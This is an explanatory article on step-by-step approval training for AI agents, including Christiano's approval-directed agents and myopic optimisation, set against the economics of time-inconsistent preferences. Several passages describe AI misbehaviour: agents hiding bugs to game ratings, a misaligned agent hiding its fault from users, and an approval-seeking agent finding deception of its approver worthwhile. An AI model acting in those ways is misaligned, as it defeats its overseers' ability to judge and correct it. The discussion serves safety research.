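# Step-by-step approval and long-run consistency in trained agents

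## Approval at each step, and the agent as a series of selves

Step-by-step approval trains an artificial agent by scoring each action as the agent takes it and making high-scoring actions more likely. The approver that gives the scores may be a person, a second AI model or a written rule. The more common method rewards the agent for the final outcome. Scoring each step lets the approver withhold reward from a move whose purpose nobody understands, but it can make it harder to form a good plan, whose steps must fit together. Whoever scores the third step may no longer accept the reasons the first step scored well, and an early step may score well by leaving a problem for a later one. Since the 1950s, economists have studied a similar problem in people who make a plan and abandon it when the time comes, even though they have learned nothing new.

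### An agent that builds software

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI that trains agents by reward. For example, an agent might be asked for a program that calculates postage. It writes tests that a correct program should pass, writes the code, writes the documentation, and releases the program to users. At each of these four steps, the agent is in a *state*, which is everything in its situation that bears on what happens next. At first the state is only the request, but later it includes the files the agent has made. The agent then takes an *action*, such as writing a particular set of tests. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. In a modern agent, the policy is a neural network, and the same network acts at all four steps. A *reward* is a number that the trainers attach to an action, and an *episode* is one run from request to release.

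What counts as one step is partly a choice. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) end a step wherever the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could adapt to. Drafting the tests, deleting them and drafting them again is a single step if the agent receives no such feedback in between.

Write r₁ to r₄ for the rewards at the four steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

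r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄,

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose the trainers reward only the outcome. Then r₁, r₂ and r₃ are zero and r₄ is, say, the users' rating of the released program. The tests earn nothing directly, and training has to carry credit back to them from the release. This can uncover strategies that no supervisor would have thought of. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, the 37th of their second game, that looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant. But the rules of Go define winning exactly, and a user rating is a much looser measure of good software. An agent that finds a surprising way to raise it may have found a better design or a way to hide the bugs.

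With approval at each step, a reviewer scores the tests before any code exists. Trainers can also train each action on its own score alone, so that r₁ affects only how the agent writes tests and r₂ affects only how it writes code. This is *one-step training*, which many papers call myopic, and it is equivalent to setting γ to zero.

### Christiano's proposal

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2014 that an agent could choose its actions by approval and have no goal for the world. In his essay, which survives on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*, an agent called Arthur estimates how a human called Hugh would rate each available action after long consideration, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur therefore maximises E[H(a)], where H(a) is Hugh's considered rating of action a. A goal-directed agent would instead maximise E[U(outcome of a)],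 where U measures how good the resulting world is.

Arthur predicts Hugh's ratings, so Hugh does not have to rate anything himself, and one Hugh can govern many Arthurs. Arthur can also predict what Hugh would conclude after hours of thought, even about a choice that Arthur makes in a second. When Arthur writes the tests for the postage program, he goes by what Hugh would think of them. Hugh's opinion may well depend on how he, rather than Arthur, expects the release to go.

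The ratings have to reflect the stakes to some degree. In Christiano's example, Arthur believes that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. To prevent this, Hugh needs to give a very low rating to crossing a bridge that will collapse, or approve only of crossings that Arthur knows are safe.

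Christiano made the proposal mainly because of how goal-directed machines fail. A machine with a slightly wrong goal has an incentive to work against its users and hide the fault. He expected an approval-directed agent to fail more mildly. If an apathetic Hugh rates actions carelessly, the agent does careless work, and someone notices. He also wanted to fix fewer decisions in advance, since in an unforeseen situation the agent would do what Hugh approved of at the time. In a follow-up essay, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, he added that actions are far easier to judge than futures. Judging a whole future might take more wisdom than anyone alive has, but judging an action well enough to guide the agent takes only what the agent knows. For example, if one of two boxes holds a diamond, Hugh can guide Arthur correctly without finding out where it is, provided he can work out which box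 is more likely to hold it given Arthur's evidence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, objected to the claim that failures would be mild, as Christiano reports in the comments to a later essay on Arbital. Yudkowsky's objection was that an agent predicting human approval might settle on a neat but false generalisation, that people approve of whatever maximises some utility function, and do something irreversible as a result. Christiano answered that any human would find such a prediction comically bad. He conceded that this leaves open how much the error is obvious to us because we are humans predicting other humans. Nobody has settled that question by argument, and it matters for any scheme that uses a learned model in place of the approver.

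Christiano acknowledged that because Arthur takes only actions that look good to both himself and Hugh, the quality of his decisions is limited by whichever of them is less able. In chess, for example, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good. Christiano hoped to raise this limit by giving Hugh computers, assistants and more time, or by having him rate very small decisions, such as which lines of play to explore, so that the whole system could become much stronger than Hugh. Even so, the first of the three concerns he listed was whether such an agent would be as useful as a goal-directed one without an extremely powerful approver, though he called himself cautiously optimistic. In the later Arbital essay, he wrote that agents of this kind have only as much foresight as their users, and that in some sense this is why they are robust.

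Later writers have been less hopeful that step-by-step approval can preserve an agent's capabilities. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) gives the example of an agent inventing new nanotechnology, which will consider plans that its approver cannot score because they use concepts the approver has never met. Farquhar and colleagues think that AlphaGo's 37th move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn under their own version of step-by-step approval. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025 because they judged that those systems' mistakes did too little harm to justify the loss of capability.

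### One person as many

Whether individually approved steps produce overall behaviour that is also approved depends on the approver. In discussing the agent's internal decisions, Christiano wrote that if Hugh, the approver, is coherent, then steps he rates highly lead to overall behaviour he approves of. Christiano argued by analogy that if each step maximises some quantity X, the resulting behaviour maximises X, but he did not say what coherence requires. By then, economists had studied that question for six decades in the case of a single person.

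This line of work starts with Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). Strotz considered a person who chooses the spending plan that looks best today but can reconsider it later. He showed that in general this person will not keep to the plan, even if all their expectations prove correct, because of how people weight the future. A person may value champagne on 26 September more because it is their birthday, or less because the date is months away. If distance affects the weight, the champagne counts for more as September approaches, and a budget drawn up in spring no longer looks best. Only a particular pattern of weights avoids this, and *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011), by Lattimore and Hutter, works out the condition for agents that act in discrete steps and collect rewards.

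Strotz concluded that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". He compared a person to a family of brothers who own an estate. The eldest always divides the year's proceeds, each brother cares about the others to different degrees, and every year the eldest dies and the next takes over. The current head can try to tie up the estate in a trust, or he can favour the brothers he likes while he still has the power. Economists call each such decision-maker within one person a *self*, meaning the person at one time, with the ranking of outcomes held at that time. Ericson and Laibson (2018) recount in *Intertemporal Choice* that Phelps and Pollak wrote down a now standard formula for such preferences in 1968 to describe successive generations, and that behavioural economists later reinterpreted each generation as a later self of one person.

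Selves can disagree without any of them being irrational in the economists' sense. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) compares a person today and the same person next year to two people with different preferences, who may both be perfectly rational.

Researchers disagree about how literally to take the idea of a person as a series of selves. Jamison and Wegener, in *Multiple Selves in Intertemporal Choice*, propose that people's brains really do treat their future selves as other people. Ericson and Laibson describe models in which a single self has stable preferences but finds it unpleasant to resist temptation. Someone who removes the option of a nap before exercising might be trying to stop a lazier later self from napping, or might want to avoid the struggle of resisting it. Much of this behaviour fits either account.

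The idea of a series of selves is better supported for an agent under one-step training than for people, because the training procedure separates the steps. The score for the release reinforces how the agent releases software and gives it no credit for the tests it wrote earlier. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as making the agent at any given time indifferent to its own results at a later time. The self that writes the tests controls the project for one step and then hands it on. The approver's scores at each step determine how that step's self ranks actions, so two selves conflict when the scores at their steps favour different plans. The comparison is limited because the same network acts at every step. What it learns from the release may change how it writes tests next time, much as a person's selves share one memory and one set of habits.

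### Two horizons and a set of motives

"Myopic" can refer to three different properties of such a system. The *approval horizon* is how far ahead the approver looks when scoring an action. The *optimisation horizon* is the number of later steps whose scores count towards reinforcing that action. In one-step training, this number is zero. The agent's *motives* are what the trained network ends up pursuing, whether or not the trainers intended it.

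An example with invented numbers shows how much the two horizons can differ. The agent can write thorough tests for its postage program, or thin ones that are correct but skip awkward cases such as overweight parcels. An automatic rule scores the code by the share of tests it passes, which is 0.6 after thorough tests and 1.0 after thin ones. Documentation and release score the same either way. A reviewer who looks only at the test file gives the thin tests 0.8, because they are short and clear, and the thorough ones 0.7. A reviewer who thinks ahead to the release gives the thin tests 0.6 and the thorough ones 0.9.

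| What training counts for the test-writing step | Reviewer looks at the tests alone | Reviewer thinks ahead to the release |
|---|---|---|
| The tests' own score | Thin tests win, 0.8 to 0.7 | Thorough tests win, 0.9 to 0.6 |
| The tests' score plus the code's score | Thin tests win, 1.8 to 1.3 | Thin tests win, 1.6 to 1.5 |

Only the far-sighted reviewer combined with one-step training produces thorough tests. Farquhar and colleagues advocate this combination and have tried it on a two-step version of this task.

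An agent's successive selves can conflict because the approver looks only a limited number of steps ahead, even if he never changes his mind about anything. Suppose a reviewer always looks exactly two steps ahead. When he scores the tests, he sees as far as the documentation, so he approves tests built around a convenient software library. He can't yet see that the library's licence will cause trouble at release. One step later, the release comes within his view, and he marks down any code that uses the library, although no new information has come to light. The agent drops the library, and the tests are wasted.

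The optimisation horizon can cause the same problem, because it determines which rewards each step is trained to maximise. If training counts every later reward in full, it selects the tests to maximise r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ and the code to maximise r₂ + r₃ + r₄. Once r₁ is in the past, both sums rank the ways of finishing the job identically. If training counts only one later reward, it selects the tests to maximise r₁ + r₂ but the code to maximise r₂ + r₃. The coding step will then give up some of r₂ to gain more of r₃, even though the tests were selected partly for r₂. Farquhar and colleagues warn that intermediate horizons tie the steps together in ways that are hard to predict, though they expect the result to be more benign than optimising the full sum. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (2021) makes the general point that almost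 any change to a consistent training objective may make it inconsistent, so the problem does not depend on copying human impatience.

An agent's motives are harder to predict, because training influences them without determining them. One-step training removes a reward for scheming across steps, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that a model with a "character" from elsewhere in its development might scheme anyway. They also note that language models trained only to predict the next word fragment still write coherent paragraphs. Christiano similarly argued in *Approval directed agents* that an agent that maximises approval in every test case may not do so in general, just as humans do not reliably maximise their number of descendants.

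*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, following a 2018 discussion by the researcher Abram Demski, distinguishes two ways an agent can care about approval. The agent may seek the approval it will receive later, in which case deceiving the approver can be a good plan. Or it may judge its plans by the approver's present standards, which would rate deceiving the approver badly. The first agent has a reason to arrange later steps to its advantage, even if training scored each step separately. The second agent's ranking of plans shifts whenever the approver's standards do. An agent that had picked up a fixed ambition of its own, such as a popular release, would be consistent across all four steps, but that consistency would not make it safer.

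An approver may endorse each step as the agent takes it, but at some later step no longer endorse the plan those steps form. The problem is to determine which approval horizons, optimisation horizons and motives prevent this. When it does happen, some of the agent's selves gain at the expense of others, which raises the question of whether an arrangement made at the first step can bind the later selves.

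## What time consistency means exactly

Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days. But when the thirtieth day comes and they can have $100 now or $110 tomorrow, they take the $100. *Time Consistent Discounting* gives this as an example of a *preference reversal*, a change in how someone ranks two future options that is caused only by the passing of time. The person has learned nothing new by the thirtieth day, and the larger payment still comes one day after the smaller, but both payments are now 30 days closer.

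### The reversal in numbers

A *discount function* is the set of weights that a self puts on rewards at the present and later steps. The self multiplies each reward by its weight, adds up the results and prefers the option with the higher total. In the formula that Phelps and Pollak wrote down in 1968, a reward now has weight 1 and a reward t periods ahead has weight

βδᵗ.

The factor δ applies again for every period of waiting. The factor β applies once to everything that is not immediate, and when it is below 1 the person is *present-biased*. Laibson's 1997 paper *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* applied such weights to a single consumer's savings and showed that such a consumer has a motive to restrict their own later choices.

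*Hyperbolic* discounting gives a reward t periods ahead the weight 1/(1 + κt), where a larger κ means more impatience. The weight falls steeply over the first few days and slowly after that. *Geometric* discounting, which economists also call exponential, gives it the weight γᵗ, so each further day of waiting reduces the weight by the same fraction. The table shows what the $100 and the $110 are worth to each kind of person as the date approaches, with parameters chosen for illustration.

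| Days until the $100 | Present-biased (β = 0.8, δ = 1) | Hyperbolic (κ = 0.2) | Geometric (γ = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 80 against 88 | 14.3 against 15.3 | 21.5 against 22.4 |
| 5 | 80 against 88 | 50 against 50 | 77.4 against 80.9 |
| 0 | 100 against 88 | 100 against 91.7 | 100 against 104.5 |

The present-biased person switches only when the $100 becomes immediate. The hyperbolic person is undecided five days before the $100 is due and prefers it after that. The geometric person never switches, because the $110 is worth 1.1γ times as much as the $100 at every distance. A less patient geometric person, with γ = 0.9, would choose the $100 at every distance, which is impatient but consistent. The present-biased formula becomes the geometric one when β = 1. *Perfect and Total Altruism* (2008) recounts that Phelps and Pollak called this case "perfect altruism" between generations, meaning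 that each generation weighs itself against the next exactly as it weighs any later generation against the one after it.

Experiments with people do find reversals of this kind. In *Temporal Discounting and Preference Reversals in Choice Between Delayed Outcomes*, Green and colleagues (1994) offered people hypothetical sums of money. When people picked a smaller, earlier sum over a larger, later one, adding the same delay to both sums reversed the choice. In *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, 34 of 36 subjects switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, earlier one as the delays to both shrank. But the experimenters varied the delays, which is not quite the same as letting a month pass and asking about the same two dates again.

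Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, tested first-year economics students twice, four weeks apart. They chose between $100 and an amount from $99 to $110 paid a week later, and made similar choices with a tenth of the money. In the first session, they chose once for payment starting that day and once for payment starting four weeks later. In the second, they chose again. More than half were time-consistent, meaning that they ranked payments on the same dates the same way in both sessions. Only about three-quarters of these students had treated the near and distant pairs of payments alike in the first session. About half of the inconsistent students had also done so, so a questionnaire given on one day would have missed their inconsistency.

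Halevy explains the gap by separating three properties:

- *Stationarity*: a self's ranking of two payments depends on the gap between them and not on how far off the pair is.
- *Time invariance*: next month's self treats a given delay just as today's self does.
- *Time consistency*: today's self and next month's self agree about the same two payments on the same two dates.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. A preference reversal measured at a single time violates stationarity, but it implies time inconsistency only if the person's preferences are also time-invariant. In an example from Schwarz, someone's preferences about wine violate stationarity, yet the person never disagrees with their later self about whether wine on day 10 would be good. Whether a trained agent's preferences are time-invariant depends on the training set-up, and they are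 not whenever the trainers give different steps different horizons.

### Which weights keep a plan intact

Strotz worked in continuous time, with a person who spends down a fixed stock. At time τ the person wants to maximise

∫ λ(t − τ) u[C(t), t] dt,

where C(t) is consumption at time t, u is the satisfaction it brings at that moment, and λ is the weight on satisfaction at distance t − τ. In the best plan, a little extra consumption is worth the same at every date once weighted, since otherwise the person could gain by moving some from one date to another. This fixes how fast the satisfaction from extra consumption must change along the plan: at each date it has to rise exactly as fast, in proportion, as λ falls.

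A later self solves the same problem but measures λ from a later date. The two selves agree about the remaining dates only if λ falls at the same proportional rate at every distance, that is, if λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k. Strotz called this the "harmony case". His intuition was that someone dividing consumption between 1957 and 1958 needs to know only the relative importance of the two years, which under geometric discounting is the same in 1957 as in 1956. Calendar dates, such as the birthday in his champagne example, do not cause inconsistency, because they enter through u, which does not shift as the person ages.

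Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, the fuller version of their 2011 paper, dropped the assumption that weights depend only on delay. Their agent acts in discrete steps, in an environment that may be random, and self k may put any weight dₜᵏ on the reward at step t. It values a plan by

dₖᵏrₖ + dₖ₊₁ᵏrₖ₊₁ + dₖ₊₂ᵏrₖ₊₂ + …

A plan here is a full policy, which specifies an action for every history the agent might encounter. So an agent that rewrites its code because a test failed is not being inconsistent if its earlier self would have wanted that response. This is hard to check from outside. *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency* finds that when people learn something between two choices, a changed choice rarely establishes inconsistency without further assumptions.

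The agent is time-consistent if, in every environment, all its selves have the same set of best policies. Lattimore and Hutter proved that this holds exactly when, for every self k, there is a number αₖ > 0 such that

dₜᵏ = αₖdₜ¹ for every step t from k onwards.

In words, each self's weights on the remaining steps must be proportional to the first self's weights on those steps.

If the weights are proportional, moving from self 1 to self k multiplies the value of every way of finishing by the same positive number, so the ranking doesn't change. The proof of the converse uses an environment with a single choice, between a reward r at step t₁ and a reward of 1 at a later step t₂.

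If self 1 puts some weight on step t₂ and self k puts none, then at r = 0 self 1 strictly prefers to wait, while self k is indifferent. Their sets of best policies differ, so consistency requires the selves to agree on which steps count. Now suppose both steps count for both selves, but the ratio of the weight on t₂ to the weight on t₁ differs between them. For any r strictly between the two ratios, the self with the lower ratio takes r and the other waits. This is a reversal, so consistency requires equal ratios for every pair of steps, which means that the selves' weights are proportional.

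The dollar example has the same structure. With β = 0.8 and δ = 1, the ratio is 1 from a month away and 0.8 on the day. The ratio of the payments, 100/110 or about 0.91, lies between these two values.

Suppose weights depend only on delay, with d₁ the weight on the present step, d₂ the weight on the next, and so on. The first two selves' weights are proportional only if d₁ = α₂d₂, d₂ = α₂d₃ and so on. Each weight is therefore the same fraction of the one before, which is Strotz's result.

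Many more kinds of discounting are time-consistent if the weight on a given delay can change with the agent's age. Any list of weights for fixed time steps is consistent if the agent uses the same list at every age. For example, power discounting can give step t the weight 1/t². At step 1, the next reward counts a quarter as much as the present one, but at step 10 it counts 83% as much. The agent grows more patient without ever changing its plan. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) tested geometric, hyperbolic and power discounting on a simulated agent that knew its environment, and reproduced several of the theoretical results in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIµ Implementation*.

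An agent can be time-inconsistent even if each of its selves discounts geometrically. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* studies agents whose discount factor changes from step to step. A self with γ = 0.9 and a successor with γ = 0.5 put different relative weights on future steps, so they can disagree.

The theorem also covers only agents that maximise a weighted sum of rewards. *Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021) lists other sources of inconsistency, including criteria that trade off the average result against the variance of results. An approver who penalises risk in that way could produce an agent whose selves at different times conflict, even without discounting.

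### Fixed end dates and sliding windows

The table shows the weights that the agent's first two selves give to the four steps of the postage program (tests, code, documentation and release) under four schemes.

| Scheme | Self 1, on steps 1 to 4 | Self 2, on steps 2 to 4 | Proportional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everything up to the release | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes |
| Count this step and the next | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
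| Present-biased, β = 0.8 and δ = 1 | 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 1, 0.8, 0.8 | No |
| Count this step only | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | No |

With a fixed end date, each self looks ahead over fewer steps than the one before but gives the remaining steps the same weights, so the selves are consistent. A window of constant length is inconsistent because its end moves forward with each step. Self 1 gives the documentation a weight of 0 and self 2 gives it a weight of 1, so self 2's weights are not a positive multiple of self 1's.

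Suppose the agent can write plain code, which scores 0.7 and leads to documentation that scores 0.2, or well-structured code, which scores 0.5 and leads to documentation that scores 0.9. Self 1 counts scores only up to the code, so it wants plain code. Self 2 also counts the documentation, so it compares totals of 0.9 and 1.4 and writes structured code. The later self makes the better choice for the whole project, so inconsistency is not always harmful. In other environments it does serious harm. Lattimore and Hutter describe a sliding-window agent that keeps putting off a reward and never collects it.

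### The cost of being nearly consistent

Exact proportionality is a strict condition, and a rounding error in the weights would break it. Lattimore and Hutter therefore also bounded what a small violation can cost. They measured *regret* by the first self's weights: the value of its best plan minus the value of what happens when each self starts on its own best plan, without expecting its successors to differ. The distance Δ between two neighbouring selves is the sum of the absolute differences between their weights, over the steps that lie ahead of both. If every reward is between 0 and 1, then

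regret ≤ ε + Δ₁,₂ + Δ₂,₃ + … + Δₜ₋₁,ₜ,

where t is the first step from which at most ε of value remains, by the first self's weights. In a short episode ε can be zero, and the sum runs to the end.

For the present-biased agent in the table, each self's weights differ from the previous self's by 0.2 on a single step. There are three such differences, so the bound on regret is 0.6. But multiplying a self's weights by a constant doesn't change its choices, and the last self has only one step to weigh. If we write that weight as 0.8 instead of 1, it matches the previous self's weight and the bound falls to 0.4, compared with the maximum of 3.4 that the first self could earn. The same rescaling is essential for geometric discounting, because if we write every self's weights as 1, γ, γ² and so on, the weights on a given step differ between selves even though their choices agree.

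Lattimore and Hutter apply the bound to an agent with consistent weights that can compute only N steps ahead. Its regret is at most the weight on roughly the next N steps beyond its first horizon. With geometric weights and γ = 0.9, that is about an eighth of the most the first self could earn when N is 20, and about half a percent when N is 50. Without discounting, the bound is uninformative, because the step just beyond the horizon matters as much as any other. A much tighter bound is not possible in general. Lattimore and Hutter constructed an environment in which waiting one more step always looks slightly better, and the first self loses almost everything that the bound allows.

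### Three separate faults

Time consistency rules out preference reversals, but a self can still gain approval now by making later steps worse. The theorem covers only what the selves want from the steps that still lie ahead of both, not whether self 2 would have wanted self 1 to act differently. Every later self may object to the situation self 1 left and still agree completely with self 1 about how best to proceed from there.

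An agent can also end up on a path that every self likes less than an alternative. Suppose each of the software project's four steps scores 0.5, and at any of the first three the agent can leave notes that lower the present score by 0.3 and raise the next by 0.5. Let the selves be present-biased, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. Each self then values the later gain at only 0.25, less than the 0.3 it would give up, so no self leaves notes. If the first three selves all left notes, the scores would be 0.2, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0. Self 1 values that path at 1.4, against 1.25 for the path without notes. The values are 1.55 and 1.0 for self 2, 1.2 and 0.75 for self 3, and 1.0 and 0.5 for self 4, so all four selves prefer the path with notes.

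This cannot happen to a time-consistent agent that follows its best plan, because the first self already gets the most it can. Not every reversal leads to it either. In the dollar example, the self on the thirtieth day prefers the $100 it takes. But it is common enough in theory. Bernheim and Ray (1987), in *Economic Growth with Intergenerational Altruism*, studied generations that care about their descendants and found that, under natural conditions, their equilibrium is never Pareto optimal in the traditional sense, meaning that some other course would have been better for at least one generation and worse for none.

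### The agent that counts one step

Ideal one-step training produces an agent whose every self puts weight 1 on its own step and 0 on all others. Self 1 therefore gives step 2 no weight, while self 2 gives it full weight. This violates the proportionality condition at the first stage of the proof, so the agent is time-inconsistent under the definition.

The agent with γ = 0 fails to be time-consistent only because of ties. Self 1 values every way of carrying out the later steps at zero, so it has no preference about the code that the coding self could strictly reverse. With a window of two steps, self 1 does have a strict preference about the code, and self 2 may go against it. The failure at γ = 0 is slight, since a geometric agent with γ = 0.001 is perfectly consistent and behaves almost exactly the same way, except that it uses the future to break ties.

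The one-step agent also avoids the fault of the missing notes, at least in its strict form. Self 1 takes the action with the highest expected score at step 1, so no other path can be better for it. But another path can be equally good for self 1 and better for its successors. For example, if two test files would both score 0.8 but one would make the code much harder to write, the agent's weights give it no reason to choose the other.

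A time-consistent agent can still raise its score at one step in a way that lowers a later score by more. Suppose a reviewer gives terse tests 0.8 and fully explained tests 0.7, and the code then scores 0.4 after the terse tests and 0.9 after the explained ones. The one-step agent writes terse tests, gaining 0.1 at the first step and losing 0.5 at the second. No self has changed its mind, and the first self has zero regret because it counts only its own score. The consistent agent with γ = 0.001 makes the same choice. A reviewer who thinks further ahead could change that choice, as with the thin tests for the postage program.

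## Naive, sophisticated and committed agents, and the training that produces them

What a time-inconsistent agent does depends on more than its discount function. It also matters what each self expects of the later selves, and whether the first self can bind them. Strotz distinguished three cases:

- A *naive agent* makes the plan that looks best now, takes its first step, and wrongly expects its later selves to carry out the rest.
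- A *sophisticated agent* correctly predicts its later selves and chooses its best response to them.
- A *committed agent* makes the plan that looks best at the start and cannot depart from it.

He and Zhou distinguish the three agents using J(t, x; π), the value that the self at step t, in state x, puts on policy π. The committed agent maximises J once, at the first step, and follows the resulting policy to the end. The naive agent maximises J again at every step but takes only the first action of each resulting policy. The sophisticated agent compares actions at step t by assuming that it will follow its actual policy from step t + 1. If the agent is time-consistent, all three methods give it the same value.

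### Four Saturdays

*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) showed how much these expectations matter. It studied an activity that a person must do exactly once before a deadline. In each period the person can do it or wait, but cannot commit to a later date. In the paper's examples β = ½ and δ = 1, so the person gives anything in the future half the weight it would have if it were immediate.

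In the first example, someone has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to them, in that order. The report earns the same reward at work whenever they write it, so only the value of the missed film matters.

| Saturday | Cost of writing now | Naive person's expected cost of waiting | Sophisticated person's expected cost of waiting |
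|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 (write on 2): waits | 2.5 (write on 2): waits |
| 2 | 5 | 4 (write on 3): waits | 6.5 (write on 4): writes |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (write on 4): waits | 6.5 (write on 4): would wait |
| 4 | 13 | Has to write | Would have to write |

A time-consistent person, with β = 1, writes the report on the first Saturday. The naive person puts it off three times, each time expecting to write it the following week, and misses the best film. To find what the sophisticated person does, we fill in the last column from the bottom. They would wait on the third Saturday, so on the second they must choose between writing then and writing on the fourth, and they write. On the first Saturday they foresee this, so they go to the cinema.

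In the second example, the person has a voucher to see one film on any one of the same four Saturdays, so the reward is immediate and there is no cost.

| Saturday | Value of going now | Naive person's expected value of waiting | Sophisticated person's expected value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6.5 (go on 4): waits | 2.5 (go on 2): goes |
| 2 | 5 | 6.5 (go on 4): waits | 4 (go on 3): would go |
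| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (go on 4): goes | 6.5 (go on 4): would go |
| 4 | 13 | – | – |

The time-consistent person waits for the film worth 13, the naive person gives in on the third Saturday, and the sophisticated person sees the worst film. Each sophisticated self knows the next one will give in, so it has less reason to hold out.

O'Donoghue and Rabin measure the harm by weighting all periods equally, as someone would before the first Saturday. By that measure, the naive person loses 10 on the report and 5 on the voucher, while the sophisticated person loses 2 on the report and 10 on the voucher. Foreseeing one's later choices therefore helps with the report but hurts with the voucher. Being able to commit on the first Saturday would help the sophisticated person only with the voucher, which they would save for the fourth Saturday. They would commit to doing the report on the second Saturday, which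 they do anyway.

Foresight can also make someone act earlier than a person with no present bias would. In a third example, a paper is worth 12 if written on Friday and 18 if written on Saturday or Sunday, and the sports broadcasts the writer would miss on those days are worth 3, 8 and 13. A time-consistent person writes on Saturday, for a net gain of 10. A sophisticated person knows that on Saturday they would put it off until Sunday. On Friday, they value writing at once at 6 − 3 = 3 and writing on Sunday at 9 − 6.5 = 2.5, so they write on Friday, although they would rather write on Saturday.

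O'Donoghue and Rabin proved that, in tasks of this kind, the sophisticated person never acts later than the naive one. When costs are immediate, the sophisticated person does at least as well as the naive one by the long-run measure. When rewards are immediate, either may do better, because by acting earlier the sophisticated person sometimes avoids a later temptation with a large delayed cost.

Even a slight present bias can do great harm. Suppose β = 0.9, there are 20 periods, and the effort a task takes grows by 10% each period. Waiting one more period always seems to reduce the effort by 1%, so the naive person waits until the end, when the task takes about six times the initial effort. The sophisticated person acts in the second period, with 10% extra effort. If a reward grows at the same rate, the sophisticated person does worse, taking it in the first period for less than a sixth of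 its final value. The naive person waits until the nineteenth period and loses only 9% of the final value.

O'Donoghue and Rabin think that real people are partly naive and partly sophisticated. People join savings clubs that restrict them, which makes no sense unless they distrust their later selves. They also keep predicting that they will have more willpower tomorrow.

### Equilibrium among the selves

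Filling in the tables from the last Saturday is an example of *backward induction*. Pollak in 1968, and Peleg and Yaari in 1973, turned Strotz's idea into a game between successive selves, each of whom moves once, as Possamaï and Rossato (2025) recount in *Variance strikes back*. An *intrapersonal equilibrium* is a plan from which no self gains by departing if the others keep to it. This has to hold in every possible situation, including those the plan never reaches, which is why the tables show what the sophisticated person would do on later Saturdays.

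*Time Consistent Discounting* gives an example in which all three types of agent act differently. Self 1 puts weights of 2, 1 and 2 on the rewards at steps 1 to 3, while self 2 puts weights of 3 and 1 on the rewards at steps 2 and 3. Self 1 can stop at once or continue, and if it continues, self 2 chooses how to finish. These action names are not from the paper.

| Path | Rewards | Value to self 1 | Value to self 2 |
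|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | – |
| Continue, then rush | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Continue, then build | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The committed agent continues and builds, which is worth 9 to self 1. The naive agent continues, expecting 9, but self 2 rushes, and the result is worth only 5. The sophisticated agent foresees that self 2 would rush, so it stops, which is worth 8.

If there is a last step and each self has finitely many options, backward induction always finds an equilibrium. Backward induction can't start without a last step, but Lattimore and Hutter proved that an equilibrium exists even then if there are finitely many actions and observations and the value of the distant future shrinks to zero. They cut the problem off at later and later steps, took an equilibrium of each shortened version, and showed that some sequence of these equilibria converges to an equilibrium of the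 full problem.

Their result allows the plan to depend on the whole history, including how many steps have passed. An agent that responds only to its current state may have no equilibrium unless it randomises. Suppose a chore gives a reward of −1 when a self does it and 3 one step later, with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. Doing it now is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 0.35 to the present self. Leaving it to the next self is worth 0.765, and leaving it undone forever is worth 0. If the rule is to do the chore whenever it is undone, the present self would rather leave it to the next one. If the rule is never to do it, the present self would rather do it now. Neither rule is an equilibrium, but doing the chore with a probability of about 7.8% at each step is, because each self is then indifferent between doing it and waiting.

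Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, note that an equilibrium without randomisation may not exist even with finitely many states. They prove that randomised equilibria exist in a much wider class of problems, with infinitely many states and unbounded rewards, provided that rewards do not grow too fast. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that an equilibrium exists in a standard economic model of repeated choices by a sophisticated, present-biased person.

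There may also be several equilibria. If the plan for the chore can depend on the step number, a self is willing to wait up to eight steps for a later self to do it, but not nine. In equilibrium, every ninth self is therefore ready to do the chore, and there are nine such plans, one for each choice of the first self to do it. Lattimore and Hutter found exactly two equilibria for the sliding-window agent that, when naive, puts off its reward forever. In one, the odd-numbered selves would collect the reward, and in the other, the even-numbered selves would. The first self prefers the even-numbered equilibrium because it gets ⅔ one step later instead of ½ now. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) reports that Krusell and Smith found a continuum of equilibria in a standard model of economic growth with present-biased consumers.

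Lattimore and Hutter think there has been too little research on how the selves would settle on one equilibrium. They see this problem as another reason to use time-consistent weights. O'Donoghue and Rabin avoid the problem by assuming that a person who is indifferent acts at once, which leaves one equilibrium in each of their examples.

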